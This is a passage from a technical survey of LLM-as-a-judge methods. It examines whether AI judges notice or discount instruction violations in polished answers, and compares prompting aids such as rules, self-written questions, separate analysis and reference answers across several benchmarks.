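These agreement rates cover only comparisons in which both judges gave a definite verdict and kept it when the two responses swapped places. For instruction adherence, about a fifth of the cases in which the judges chose different winners met these conditions. When verdicts didn't have to be consistent across orders, the judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% against 76.7% on matched items). The judges also often disagreed about whether an attribute favored either response at all.

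Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time on average, which Cao and colleagues treat as evidence that the judges' priorities differ. The rate was highest on pairs from IF-RewardBench, at 27.8%. But if one judge detects a broken constraint and the other finds no difference in constraint satisfaction, that does not count as a conflict, so a missed violation can look like a difference in priorities. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that unresolved attributes may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

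To estimate priorities, they fitted a logistic model to each judge's own choices:

$$P(y_j = A \mid \mathbf{d}_j) \approx \sigma\big(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{d}_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ lists judge $j$'s attribute comparisons, each 1 if answer A has more of the quality, −1 if B does, and 0 if there is no consistent verdict. The weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ measure how strongly each comparison predicts the choice, and $b_j$ accounts for any general tendency to choose A or B. The model has the same form as the two-feature model above, but with 87 features.

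The fitted weights suggest that polish isn't the judges' main criterion. On a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1, constraint satisfaction scored 2.49 and instruction adherence 2.28, compared with 0.80 for verbosity, 0.65 for detail and 0.41 for formatting. But surface quality is spread over many attributes, and several small weights in the same direction can outweigh one large weight. The importance figures are averages of absolute values, so they don't show which weights share a direction.

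Judges also differ in which attributes they weight most. In a version of the fit that gave every judge the same attribute comparisons, instruction adherence had the largest positive weight for Gemma-4-31B, at 0.52. With everything else equal, an advantage in adherence would raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 63%. Advantages in a few other attributes could cancel that gain. For Mistral-Small-24B, the largest positive weight was on formatting, at 0.23, so it is more likely than Gemma to discount violations, though its overall choices may also reflect an extra system prompt in its run.

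These weights describe past choices and may not reflect how a judge computes its verdict. They are also hard to estimate for the same reason as with reward models. If the answer that better follows the instruction is usually also the more polished one in the collection, we can't be very confident how much each quality affected the choices.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from each source's reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved, so changing priorities alone corrected some errors. The RM-Bench results should be read cautiously because every pair the study took from it set a plain correct answer against a richly formatted wrong one. Several judges became nearly perfect there after reweighting, but a rule that penalized formatting could achieve this without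 checking correctness. Across the other 16 sources, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2024) reached a harsher conclusion, that judges implicitly put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, even though prompt writers usually intend the reverse. Both studies look at a judge's priorities across many ordinary comparisons, but neither counts how often a judge chooses the polished answer after it has demonstrably noticed the violation.

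### The gap between checking constraints and choosing a winner

On IF-RewardBench, GLM-4.6's correlation with the correct rankings was 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 without one. The gap could be a measure of discounting, if the judge detects violations when asked about them but disregards them when choosing.

Wen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that without a checklist the judge probably has trouble finding the constraints in a complex instruction. Their results for different kinds of instruction fit this explanation. The table shows how much the checklist raised each judge's correlation.

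| Judge | Single request | Several turns of conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.028 | +0.139 | +0.066 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.002 | +0.072 | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.038 | +0.155 | +0.207 |
| GLM-4.6 | +0.070 | +0.165 | +0.220 |

When all the constraints were in a single request, the checklist made little difference to three of the four judges, and two did slightly better without it. It helped much more when the constraints came from earlier turns or a system prompt, where a judge can more easily overlook them. If judges generally discounted violations, their scores should be lower on single requests too. Part of the gap for system prompts may have another cause, since some judges noticed that the system prompt and the user's message conflicted but prioritized the wrong one.

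These pairs are also a poor test of discounting because most of them lack a lure, so most of the errors presumably have other causes. A checklist doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will notice violations. GLM-4.6's F1 score for violations was only 0.53 even with the constraints spelled out.

### An experiment that would separate the two

A tester could measure $d$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ directly by giving one judge two tasks on the same polished violations. In one conversation, the judge chooses between the two answers without a checklist. In separate conversations, it sees one answer at a time and decides whether that answer meets each constraint. People or a verifier would first confirm which answer breaks the instruction. The tester would show the two answers in both orders and repeat the constraint questions, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as noticing.

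Here is an invented result for 200 pairs, counting one choice per pair.

| | Chose the adherent answer | Chose the polished violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the violation | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Missed the violation | 16 | 64 | 80 |

The rows give $d = 0.6$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.2$, the values used at the start. The judge is right on 124 pairs, or 62%. With this many pairs, the estimate of $p_1$ is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, and the estimate of $p_2$ by about 9.

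Polish may not have caused all 12 errors after noticing. To check, the tester needs two more versions of each pair, one with equally polished answers and one in which the adherent answer is more polished. If the judge makes as many errors after noticing when polish is equal, something else is causing them. The version with the more polished adherent answer would show whether the judge has merely learned to prefer plain writing, as reweighting may have taught some judges to do on RM-Bench. Comparing $d$ across the versions would also show whether polish makes the judge more likely to mark a broken constraint as met. If it does, polish is causing the judge to miss violations as well as discount them.

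A direct question can also prompt a check that the judge doesn't make when it only chooses a winner. Judge B in the earlier table noticed 95% of violations when questioned, but it may not have considered the constraints at all while comparing the answers. The tester can add a third task, in which the judge chooses again with its own constraint verdicts in the prompt. If its accuracy on the pairs where it noticed the violation rises from 64% to nearly 100%, it had been failing to check. If its accuracy stays near 64%, it is discounting the violation in the strict sense, because it still prefers the polished answer when the prompt includes the violation.

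The data from Cao and colleagues come close to this design, since each judge gave both an overall choice and a verdict on adherence for the same pairs. But the data don't include verdicts on named constraints or a controlled difference in polish.

For a reward model, the tester would edit answers and record how the score changes. One edit breaks a constraint, for example by adding a forbidden word, but otherwise leaves the writing alone, while another improves the writing without affecting any constraint. If the first edit doesn't change the score, the model has missed the violation. If the first lowers the score by 2 points and the second raises it by 3, the model discounts the violation.

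## Which prompts and rubrics improve the choice?

Rules that tell a judge what to prioritize may stop it from discounting a violation of the instruction, and questions about the particular instruction may help it notice one. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, a few sentences of such rules raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%, and adding questions and a reference answer raised it to 82.8%. Rules did little for some weaker judges, and most of the more elaborate methods add little or nothing on ordinary pairs.

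### Rules, Metrics and Swap

Zeng and colleagues tested three additions to the plain prompt. The first, Rules, is a short list placed before the instruction and the two answers. Under the first rule, the judge should check whether an answer "honestly/precisely/closely executes the instruction" before considering helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. The second rule is that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires. The third is that the judge should be objective and ignore the order of the answers. In the Catalonia pair, the long paragraph breaks the first rule by leaving out the referendum and the second by describing the region's language and economy.

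Metrics takes two steps. The judge first sees only the instruction and writes up to three questions for assessing any answer to it, starting with the most important. It then receives those questions along with the two answers and makes its choice. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy," GPT-4 wrote questions that asked:

1. whether the answer gives exactly three tips;
2. whether the tips are relevant and good for health;
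3. whether the answer avoids any information or advice beyond the three tips.

These questions form a small checklist, although the judge doesn't have to answer them one by one or add up a score. The judge writes them before it sees either answer, so polish can't influence them. But if the judge overlooks a constraint, the questions will leave it out. Three questions may also be too few for a complex request. The instructions in IF-RewardBench, for example, average 5.4 constraints.

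With Swap, the judge compares the answers in both orders and explains each verdict. If the verdicts conflict, a third prompt presents the two explanations as a debate between two assistants, and the judge makes the final decision.

### How much of the gap GPT-4 closed

| GPT-4's prompt | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial positional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
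| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules and Swap | 94.5% | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules and Metrics | 93.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules, Metrics and a reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

The two experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they both judged, which gives a rough ceiling for accuracy. The share of the gap that a prompt closes is

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{plain}}}{95 - A_{\text{plain}}}$$

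where $A$ is accuracy in percent. Rules alone close $7.7/21.9$, or about 35% of the gap. The best combination closes $9.7/21.9$, or about 44%.

These shares are probably too low. The averages in the table give each subset equal weight, but the experts judged a random sample of pairs, in which large subsets such as NEIGHBOR count for more. If every pair counts equally, GPT-4's accuracy rises from 71.2% to 81.0% with Rules and to 84.5% with the best combination. These gains close 41% and 56% of the gap, respectively. The ceiling is also uncertain because the experts judged only 60 adversarial pairs.

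The questions helped mainly on NEIGHBOR, where they raised accuracy from 78.7% to 83.2%. On GPTOUT, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 73.4%, though that is only four choices out of 94. An unhelpful answer can sometimes do what the instruction literally asks. For instance, the reply "Nickname" might pass a question about whether the answer offers a nickname.

Two other additions didn't help. When Zeng and colleagues added worked examples to the Rules prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell slightly, from 80.8% without examples to 79.7% with one and 79.5% with two. When they had several copies of GPT-4 debate the answers in different assigned roles, accuracy was 78.9%.

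### Weaker judges

The table gives accuracy on the adversarial pairs in percent.

| Judge | Plain | Rules | Rules and Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 47.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 32.6 | 37.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 30.6% with Rules. That drop is too small to show that Rules hurt it, but they clearly didn't help. Its positional agreement rose from 53.9% to 61.3%, so it became more consistent, but it still mostly preferred the wrong answer. These figures imply that the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 45% to 50%, while the share it got right in both orders rose from 9% to 11%. The filter selected pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong, which may have made its preferences especially hard to change.

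Rules helped GPT-4 much more than Metrics did, while the reverse was true for ChatGPT. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4 may have often detected violations but given them too little weight, while ChatGPT may have often missed them. The priorities listed in Rules would be little help to a model that can't identify which answer follows the instruction, but the specific questions in Metrics might direct it to what it should check. But this evidence is indirect, because Rules may also have led GPT-4 to check the instruction more carefully.

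Swap mainly makes verdicts more consistent. It builds on a prompt that combines Rules with an explanation before each verdict. With that prompt alone, GPT-4 had 76.6% accuracy and 87.6% agreement. Those figures imply that GPT-4 was right in both answer orders on 70.4% of pairs and gave conflicting verdicts on 12.4%. Swap can change only the conflicting verdicts, so it could raise accuracy to at most 82.8%. Accuracy with Swap was 80.1%, which means GPT-4 settled about 78% of its conflicts correctly.

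By the same calculation, ChatGPT settled about half of its conflicts correctly, no better than chance. Its agreement rose from 53.0% to 80.1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 33.2% to 33.3%, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have seen a large improvement.

### Does the rule against extra content give the test away?

Many of LLMBar's worse answers contain details that nobody asked for. A rule against extra content therefore gives the judge a hint about how Zeng and colleagues built the pairs, and part of the gain may come from that hint.

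The results for the four subsets are consistent with this objection. With the rules, GPT-4 made 39 more correct choices out of 268 on NEIGHBOR, where the worse answer usually came from a stronger writer, but only one more out of 94 on GPTOUT, where the worse answer was deliberately unhelpful. However, the rule about putting the instruction first could have produced the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues tested the rules only together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

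With Rules, GPT-4 made four more correct choices out of 200 on the natural pairs, so the rule against extra content did no visible harm there. However, those pairs are also labeled by which answer follows the instruction. Pairs labeled by general preference would be a harder test, since people might like some of the extra content.

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares judging methods on both parts of LLMBar, and on 200 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 411 from InstruSum. Graduate students with relevant expertise chose the answer they preferred in each MT-Bench pair. Each InstruSum instruction asks for an article summary that meets a specific requirement, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all the annotators agreed.

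Liu and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, compared their base prompt with the prompts of three popular automatic benchmarks. The base prompt comes from Zeng and colleagues and appears to include Rules. GPT-4 scored 79.3% with it on the adversarial pairs. That is close to the 81.0% GPT-4 gets with Rules when every pair counts equally, and well above the 71.2% it gets with the plain prompt.

| Source of the prompt | LLMBar adversarial | InstruSum | MT-Bench |
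|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 84.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 78.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 76.5% | 83.7% |

Changing only the prompt changed GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 14 points. The base prompt also did best on InstruSum, which doesn't deliberately pair a good summary with a polished wrong one, so the prompt's advantage doesn't come only from hinting at LLMBar's design.

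On MT-Bench, the base prompt did worst, by three to four points, but that gap is uncertain with only 200 pairs and was less clear for other judges. Averaged over 25 open models, the base prompt scored 70.7% on MT-Bench, compared with 72.1% for the Arena-Hard prompt, 70.7% for the WildBench prompt and 63.1% for the AlpacaEval prompt. The objection is therefore partly right. A prompt that puts the instruction first works best when the instruction determines which answer is better, but it may score a few points lower when the labels reflect general preference.

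### Which gains carry over to other models and data

Liu and colleagues also combined the 25 open models with 15 judging methods, making 375 evaluators. The table gives each method's average accuracy across the 25 models, in percent. The base prompt probably already includes Rules, so the other rows show how much each method raises or lowers accuracy relative to that prompt.

| Method | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
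|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Swap | 75.6 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| Metrics | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Metrics and a reference answer | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| PRePair | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 |
| Comparison by aspect, in two stages | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

Metrics added 2.7 points on the adversarial pairs and 1.1 on the natural ones, but nothing on the other two sets. PRePair, in which the judge analyzes each answer separately before comparing them, had the largest adversarial gain, at 8.3 points, but lost a statistically significant 2.2 points on InstruSum. The lack of a gain on InstruSum is surprising because its instructions set specific requirements. Those instructions also average about 1,150 words, far more than LLMBar's, and the difficulty may come more from checking a summary against the article than from resisting a polished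 answer.

The last row shows that dividing a judgment into parts can make it less accurate. The judge first compares the answers on separate qualities, then uses its notes to pick a winner. Liu and colleagues give accuracy, diversity, fluency and safety as examples of these qualities. The method had the best average on MT-Bench, but on the adversarial pairs it scored 11 points below the base prompt and well below chance. Metrics also divides the judgment, but its questions are based on the particular instruction. A list of general qualities can favor a fluent answer that ignores the instruction, because that answer may do well on several of them.

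The gains also depend on the judge. The best method for Llama-3.1-8B raised its adversarial accuracy by 18.5 points over the base prompt, while the best for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B added 4.7. These figures are somewhat inflated because Liu and colleagues chose the best of 14 alternatives after seeing the scores. Across all four datasets, weaker models tended to gain more, but a few were too weak to gain much on the adversarial pairs. Llama-2-7B, which was close to chance, gained only 0.2 points on them. PRePair worked best for the weaker models, and Metrics with a reference answer worked better for the stronger ones.

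A developer who can afford a stronger judge will usually gain more from it than from an elaborate prompt for a weak one. Averaged over the four datasets, the 25 models ranged from 50.3% to 84.2%, while the 15 methods ranged from 60.8% to 67.9%.

### Judging each answer alone first

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced PRePair in *The Comparative Trap* because they suspected that seeing two answers side by side draws a judge's attention to superficial differences. They asked judges to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. The researchers then read the explanations for 100 wrong choices on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose.

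In those cases, the judge seems to have discounted the flaw rather than missed it. The count covers only wrong choices, so it doesn't show how often a judge that notices a violation then chooses correctly. The example in the paper is also debatable. The task was to write a witty headline summarizing an article about spinach increasing intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", which seems to meet both requirements, but the headline labeled as better is a question about whether spinach is the new brain food.

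PRePair has three steps:

1. The judge analyzes the first answer without seeing the second.
2. In a separate call, it analyzes the second answer without seeing the first.
3. It receives both answers and both analyses, and chooses.

In one LLMBar pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 Turbo explained its comparison in a single step, it chose the list for its breadth. With PRePair, it noted in its analysis of the list that the instruction called for only one example, and it chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

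The next table gives accuracy on the adversarial pairs. All the prompts already included Rules.

| Judge | Direct comparison | PRePair | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 53.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 70.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

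Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% relative to each judge's starting score. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for GPT-4o to 22 for Llama. Another table in the paper gives Llama a higher starting score for direct comparison, 61.4%, which would reduce its gain to about 9 points. The lower starting score is more plausible, since Liu and colleagues got 50.9% from the same model with their base prompt.

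To test whether the separate calls mattered, Jeong and colleagues also had judges write both analyses in a single response, with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored only 37.6%, so nearly all of its gain came from analyzing each answer alone. GPT-4o was equally accurate either way.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better still when they simply scored each answer separately and never compared them. Earlier, Zeng and colleagues had found no such advantage for GPT-4 when they added Rules: it scored 80.8% whether it compared the answers or rated them separately. One likely reason for the different result is that Jeong and colleagues didn't rely on a single whole-number score. They used the probability $p(s)$ that the judge gives to each score $s$ from 1 to 5 and calculated the average:

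$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 90% probability of scoring 4 and a 10% probability of scoring 3, for an average of 3.9. For the other answer, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, for an average of 3.6. The answers would tie if each received its most likely score, 4, but the averages rank the first one higher.

Scoring answers separately can lower accuracy on ordinary pairs. On the Chat part of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 90.2% this way and 93.9% when it compared the answers directly. On MT-Bench, PRePair left GPT-4o's accuracy almost unchanged (69.5% against 69.4%) but lowered GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 67.2% to 64.1%. Like Rules, this approach seems most useful when a developer expects polished answers that ignore the instruction.

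PRePair can be combined with questions that the judge writes first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.9% with the questions alone, 54.2% with PRePair alone and 58.3% with both. PRePair adds relatively few calls when a developer compares many answers to one instruction, because the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer. Comparing eight answers in every pairing and both orders takes 56 calls, and analyzing each answer once adds eight more.

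### One rubric for all the answers

With Metrics, a judge writes questions for a single comparison. When it ranks several answers to the same instruction, it can instead write one rubric and use it for every pair. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether this makes its judgments more consistent. They suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair, for example by rewarding depth in one comparison and brevity in the next, and called this situational preference.

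The test has 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question. A judge compares every pair in both orders. The first measure, inconsistency, is 100% minus positional agreement. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, the count is two, because reversing both verdicts on A and C makes the ranking consistent.

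On the harder version of the test, in which one model wrote all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 25.0% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 43.6%. Having a judge write one rubric per question reduced inconsistency by 16.1% and the second measure by 11.0%. With that reduction in inconsistency, a judge that had changed its verdict on six of the 15 pairs would change it on about five.

These measures don't use gold labels, so a judge that always ranked the longest answer first could get a perfect score on both. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to make fewer errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 13 models. But making a given judge more consistent may not make it more accurate, as ChatGPT's results with Swap showed.

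Feng and colleagues also tested debates between copies of a model. Debate raised the inconsistency of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier version of the test, in which six models of different ability wrote the answers. Liu and colleagues found that debate lowered average accuracy by about four points. Given these results and GPT-4's slightly lower score on LLMBar, developers have little reason to pay for the extra calls.

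### Newer judges and changing rubrics

Most of these results come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they may overstate how much current judges would gain on LLMBar. PRePair hardly helped GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash has little room to improve because it already scores 88.7% on the adversarial pairs. Wen and colleagues report no plain-prompt score for Gemini 3 Flash, so the effect of Rules on it is unknown.

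Judges have more room to improve on IF-RewardBench, where they did better with checklists that people had corrected, although the grading format changed too. A clearer test would have a current judge grade the same pairs in the same format with no checklist, with a checklist it wrote itself, and with one that a person had corrected.

Improving a rubric on one benchmark can make it worse elsewhere. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that small, reasonable-looking edits can preserve a judge's benchmark score while shifting its preferences on other data. After each change, developers should recheck the judge on labeled examples of the requests it will grade, including some where the plainer answer is right.

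## Does a reference answer help?

A judge comparing two answers can also be given a reference answer, written by the judge itself, a stronger model or a person. On LLMBar, a reference usually raises accuracy by a few points, and by more if the prompt explains how to use it. A reference can lower accuracy when it is wrong or when the instruction has many good answers.

Zeng and colleagues called the judge twice. In the first call, it received only the instruction and answered it. In the second, it received the two answers to compare, along with its own, which the prompt described as the work of "a strong AI assistant."

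As with the questions in Metrics, the judge writes its reference answer before it sees either answer in the pair. Suppose its reference for the Catalonia question is "Catalonia held an independence referendum." The reference shows how much an answer should cover and what form it should take. The short answer nearly matches it, while the long paragraph's sentences about language and the economy stand out as additions.

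In the first call, Zeng and colleagues told the model to respond concisely. A short reference makes any long answer look excessive, which may counter a judge's preference for longer answers even if the judge never checks whether they follow the instruction. Zeng and colleagues didn't try longer references, so part of the benefit may come simply from the reference being short.

### Does a better writer make a better reference?

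With Rules in the prompt, a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote itself raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 82.6%, or 11 more correct choices out of 638. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 31.7%, or from 27.0% to 30.7% if every pair counts equally. It made 33 more correct choices on NEIGHBOR and GPTINST and nine fewer on GPTOUT and MANUAL.

The grading model Prometheus gained much more. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 59.7% when it received references from GPT-4, with gains of 9 to 14 points on each adversarial subset. References may help more when a better model writes them, but Prometheus is also a different judge from ChatGPT and scores answers one at a time, which could account for some of the difference.

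A fairer comparison uses the same judge and changes only the writer. Liu and colleagues did this with 25 open models, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did it with 11. The table gives average accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

| Reference | 25 judges | 11 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Written by the judge | 57.5% | 66.7% |
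| Written by GPT-4o | 58.0% | 66.3% |

A reference answer added four to five points, but it hardly mattered who wrote it. Many LLMBar instructions are easy, such as giving three health tips, and a small model can probably write an adequate reference for them. The two studies share lead authors and several judges, so they are not fully independent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, found that references helped more when a stronger model wrote them. Their fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.1% on LLMBar without a reference, 58.9% with references from Llama and 63.0% with references from GPT-4. The writer's ability should matter most when the instruction is hard to carry out, which can be tested with Zeng and colleagues' addition problems.

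### Adding in base 9

In one of these problems, the judge has to decide which of two answers correctly adds 75 and 48 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. Five plus eight is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 carries. Seven plus four plus the carried 1 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the sum is 134. The wrong answer is presented as base 9 addition, but it carries at ten as usual and gets 123.

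The same two answers also appear with an instruction to add in base 10, which makes 123 correct. The table gives accuracy under three prompts, all of which include Rules.

| Judge | Prompt | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Verdict only | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4 | Explanation, then verdict | 84.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | Own questions and reference | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| PaLM 2 | Verdict only | 46.3% | 55.6% |
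| PaLM 2 | Explanation, then verdict | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PaLM 2 | Own questions and reference | 92.6% | 52.8% |

The published percentages fit a set of 54 base-9 problems. With Rules alone, GPT-4 chose the solution worked in base 10 in both presentation orders on 35 problems, and the correct solution in both orders on only four. With questions and a reference answer it had generated itself, it chose the correct solution in both orders on 49.

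Asking GPT-4 to explain its choice didn't help it judge base-9 arithmetic. A judge that reads "5+8=13" may accept it because it is correct in base 10, and its explanation can repeat the mistake. If the judge solves the problem first, it has to work out 5+8 in base 9 before it sees the familiar answer. Solving first could also help with other instructions that depart from a usual assumption.

However, Zeng and colleagues added the questions and the reference together, so either could have produced the improvement. The questions may have prompted GPT-4 to check each column in base 9. Zeng and colleagues also chose problems that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly with zero, one, two and four worked examples, but correctly with 16. The reference prompt included no worked examples, so many of the references probably contained errors. Those references might still have helped if GPT-4 used base 9 but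 made a mistake in one step, or the questions may have produced most of the improvement.

PaLM 2's results are better evidence that the reference writer's ability matters. The same two aids doubled its accuracy in base 10 but left it near chance in base 9. PaLM 2 could probably add in base 10 but not in base 9, so only its base-10 references were useful.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

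Zeng and colleagues' prompt included a reference but little guidance on using it. Shi and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, note how it carries out the instruction, and mark down content that goes beyond it. It also calls for brief answers unless the instruction requires an explanation. The table gives average accuracy for their 11 judges. GPT-4o wrote all the references.

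| Prompt | LLMBar adversarial | InstruSum | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt, no reference | 61.7% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| Base prompt with reference | 66.3% | 70.7% | 74.5% |
| New prompt, no reference | 67.8% | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| New prompt with reference | 74.9% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| Choose the answer closer to the reference | 74.1% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

Without a reference, the new prompt gained six points on LLMBar but lost almost four on MT-Bench. Strict rules about the instruction had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Adding the reference gained another seven points on LLMBar and more than made up the loss on MT-Bench. A reference may show the judge when extra detail is appropriate, which a general rule against extra content can't do.

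In the last row, the judge was prompted to pick the answer more similar to the reference. This prompt did almost as well as the full instructions, so similarity to a good answer may explain most of the gain. But a judge that relies on similarity will repeat any mistakes in the reference.

Weak judges benefited most from references. The study tested 11 judges, all from 2024, on five datasets. Adding references to the new prompt raised Mistral-7B's average accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's from 83.3% to 82.4%. Shi and colleagues also report that references edited by people improved every frontier judge they tried on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. This suggests that a strong judge can still benefit from a reference better than one it could write.

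They then tested whether these judgments were useful in training. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on references from DeepSeek-V3, then had it judge pairs of its own answers and trained it on its preferences. On AlpacaEval, the model scored 73.1% when it had judged with references and 67.5% when it had judged without them. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 58.7% and 53.8%. Generating references for all 60,000 training instructions cost about $40. Both benchmarks rely on language-model judges, so the higher scores don't establish that the model followed instructions better.

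### When the reference is wrong

A reference can break the same constraint as the polished answer. Suppose the instruction asks for exactly 23 words, and the judge writes a reference of 60. A polished 60-word answer will then resemble the reference more than the plain 23-word answer does. GPT-4 scored 55.6% on the CONSTRAINT pairs when it used questions and a reference it had written itself, but Zeng and colleagues didn't measure how many of those references met the constraint. A developer could run a verifier on each reference and have the judge rewrite any that fail.

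Let $q$ be the share of references that follow the instruction. If the judge's accuracy is $a_g$ with good references, $a_b$ with bad ones and $a_0$ with none, references improve its accuracy when

$$q\,a_g + (1-q)\,a_b > a_0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{a_0-a_b}{a_g-a_b}$$

For example, suppose $a_g$ is 90% and $a_b$ is 50%. A judge that scores 70% without references improves with them if more than half are good. A judge that scores 80% without references improves only if more than three quarters are good.

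*Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that writing its own reference answer helps an AI judge spot errors it would otherwise tend to overlook. However, a judge that is confident in its own wrong answer will mark down correct ones, so the paper recommends the method mainly for judges that answer accurately on the subject.

### When several answers are valid

A reference can also be correct but too narrow. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the instruction is to classify "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group. One answer is "Happy -> Emotions," and the other is "Emotions." GPT-4's reference answer was that the words are synonyms, which is also reasonable. When GPT-4 then judged the two answers, it faulted both for not mentioning synonyms and chose the first, which classifies only one of the words.

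Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by adapting the reference to the answers. They pick one of the two answers at random and have a model revise it to follow the instruction, using the other as guidance. The judge then uses the revised answer as its reference. In the example, the revised reference was "Emotions," and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, with GPT-4 also writing the references.

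| Reference | LLMBar | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 81.2% | 70.9% |
| Direct answer to the instruction | 79.9% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Revised from one of the answers | 79.0% | 83.0% | 72.9% |

The direct answer helped most on LLMBar but reduced accuracy on AlpacaFarm, where the requests are more open-ended. Revised references helped on all three. For story endings, human-written references lowered the Kendall correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings from 0.238 to 0.176, while revised ones raised it to 0.251. The extra call alone doesn't explain the gains, because three rounds of judging without a reference, followed by a majority vote, reached only 74.9% on LLMBar.

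About half the time, revision starts from the polished answer that ignores the instruction, and a model that misses the violation will carry it into the reference. This doesn't seem to have happened often on LLMBar, where revised references did nearly as well as direct ones.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests the effect of several valid answers more directly, although its judges look for factual errors instead of broken instructions. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect items. When checking summaries, a judge scored 0.769 with the source article, 0.552 with only a reference and 0.565 with neither. Given both, it seemed to rely mainly on the reference, and it marked correct sentences as errors. On questions with a single right answer, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.645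 with neither. Part of the reference's advantage there is automatic, because a correct answer repeats it.

### References written by people

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested human-written references on 1,752 pairs of answers. Four people chose the better answer in each pair without seeing the reference. Their choices record general preference, so they are only indirect evidence about following instructions.

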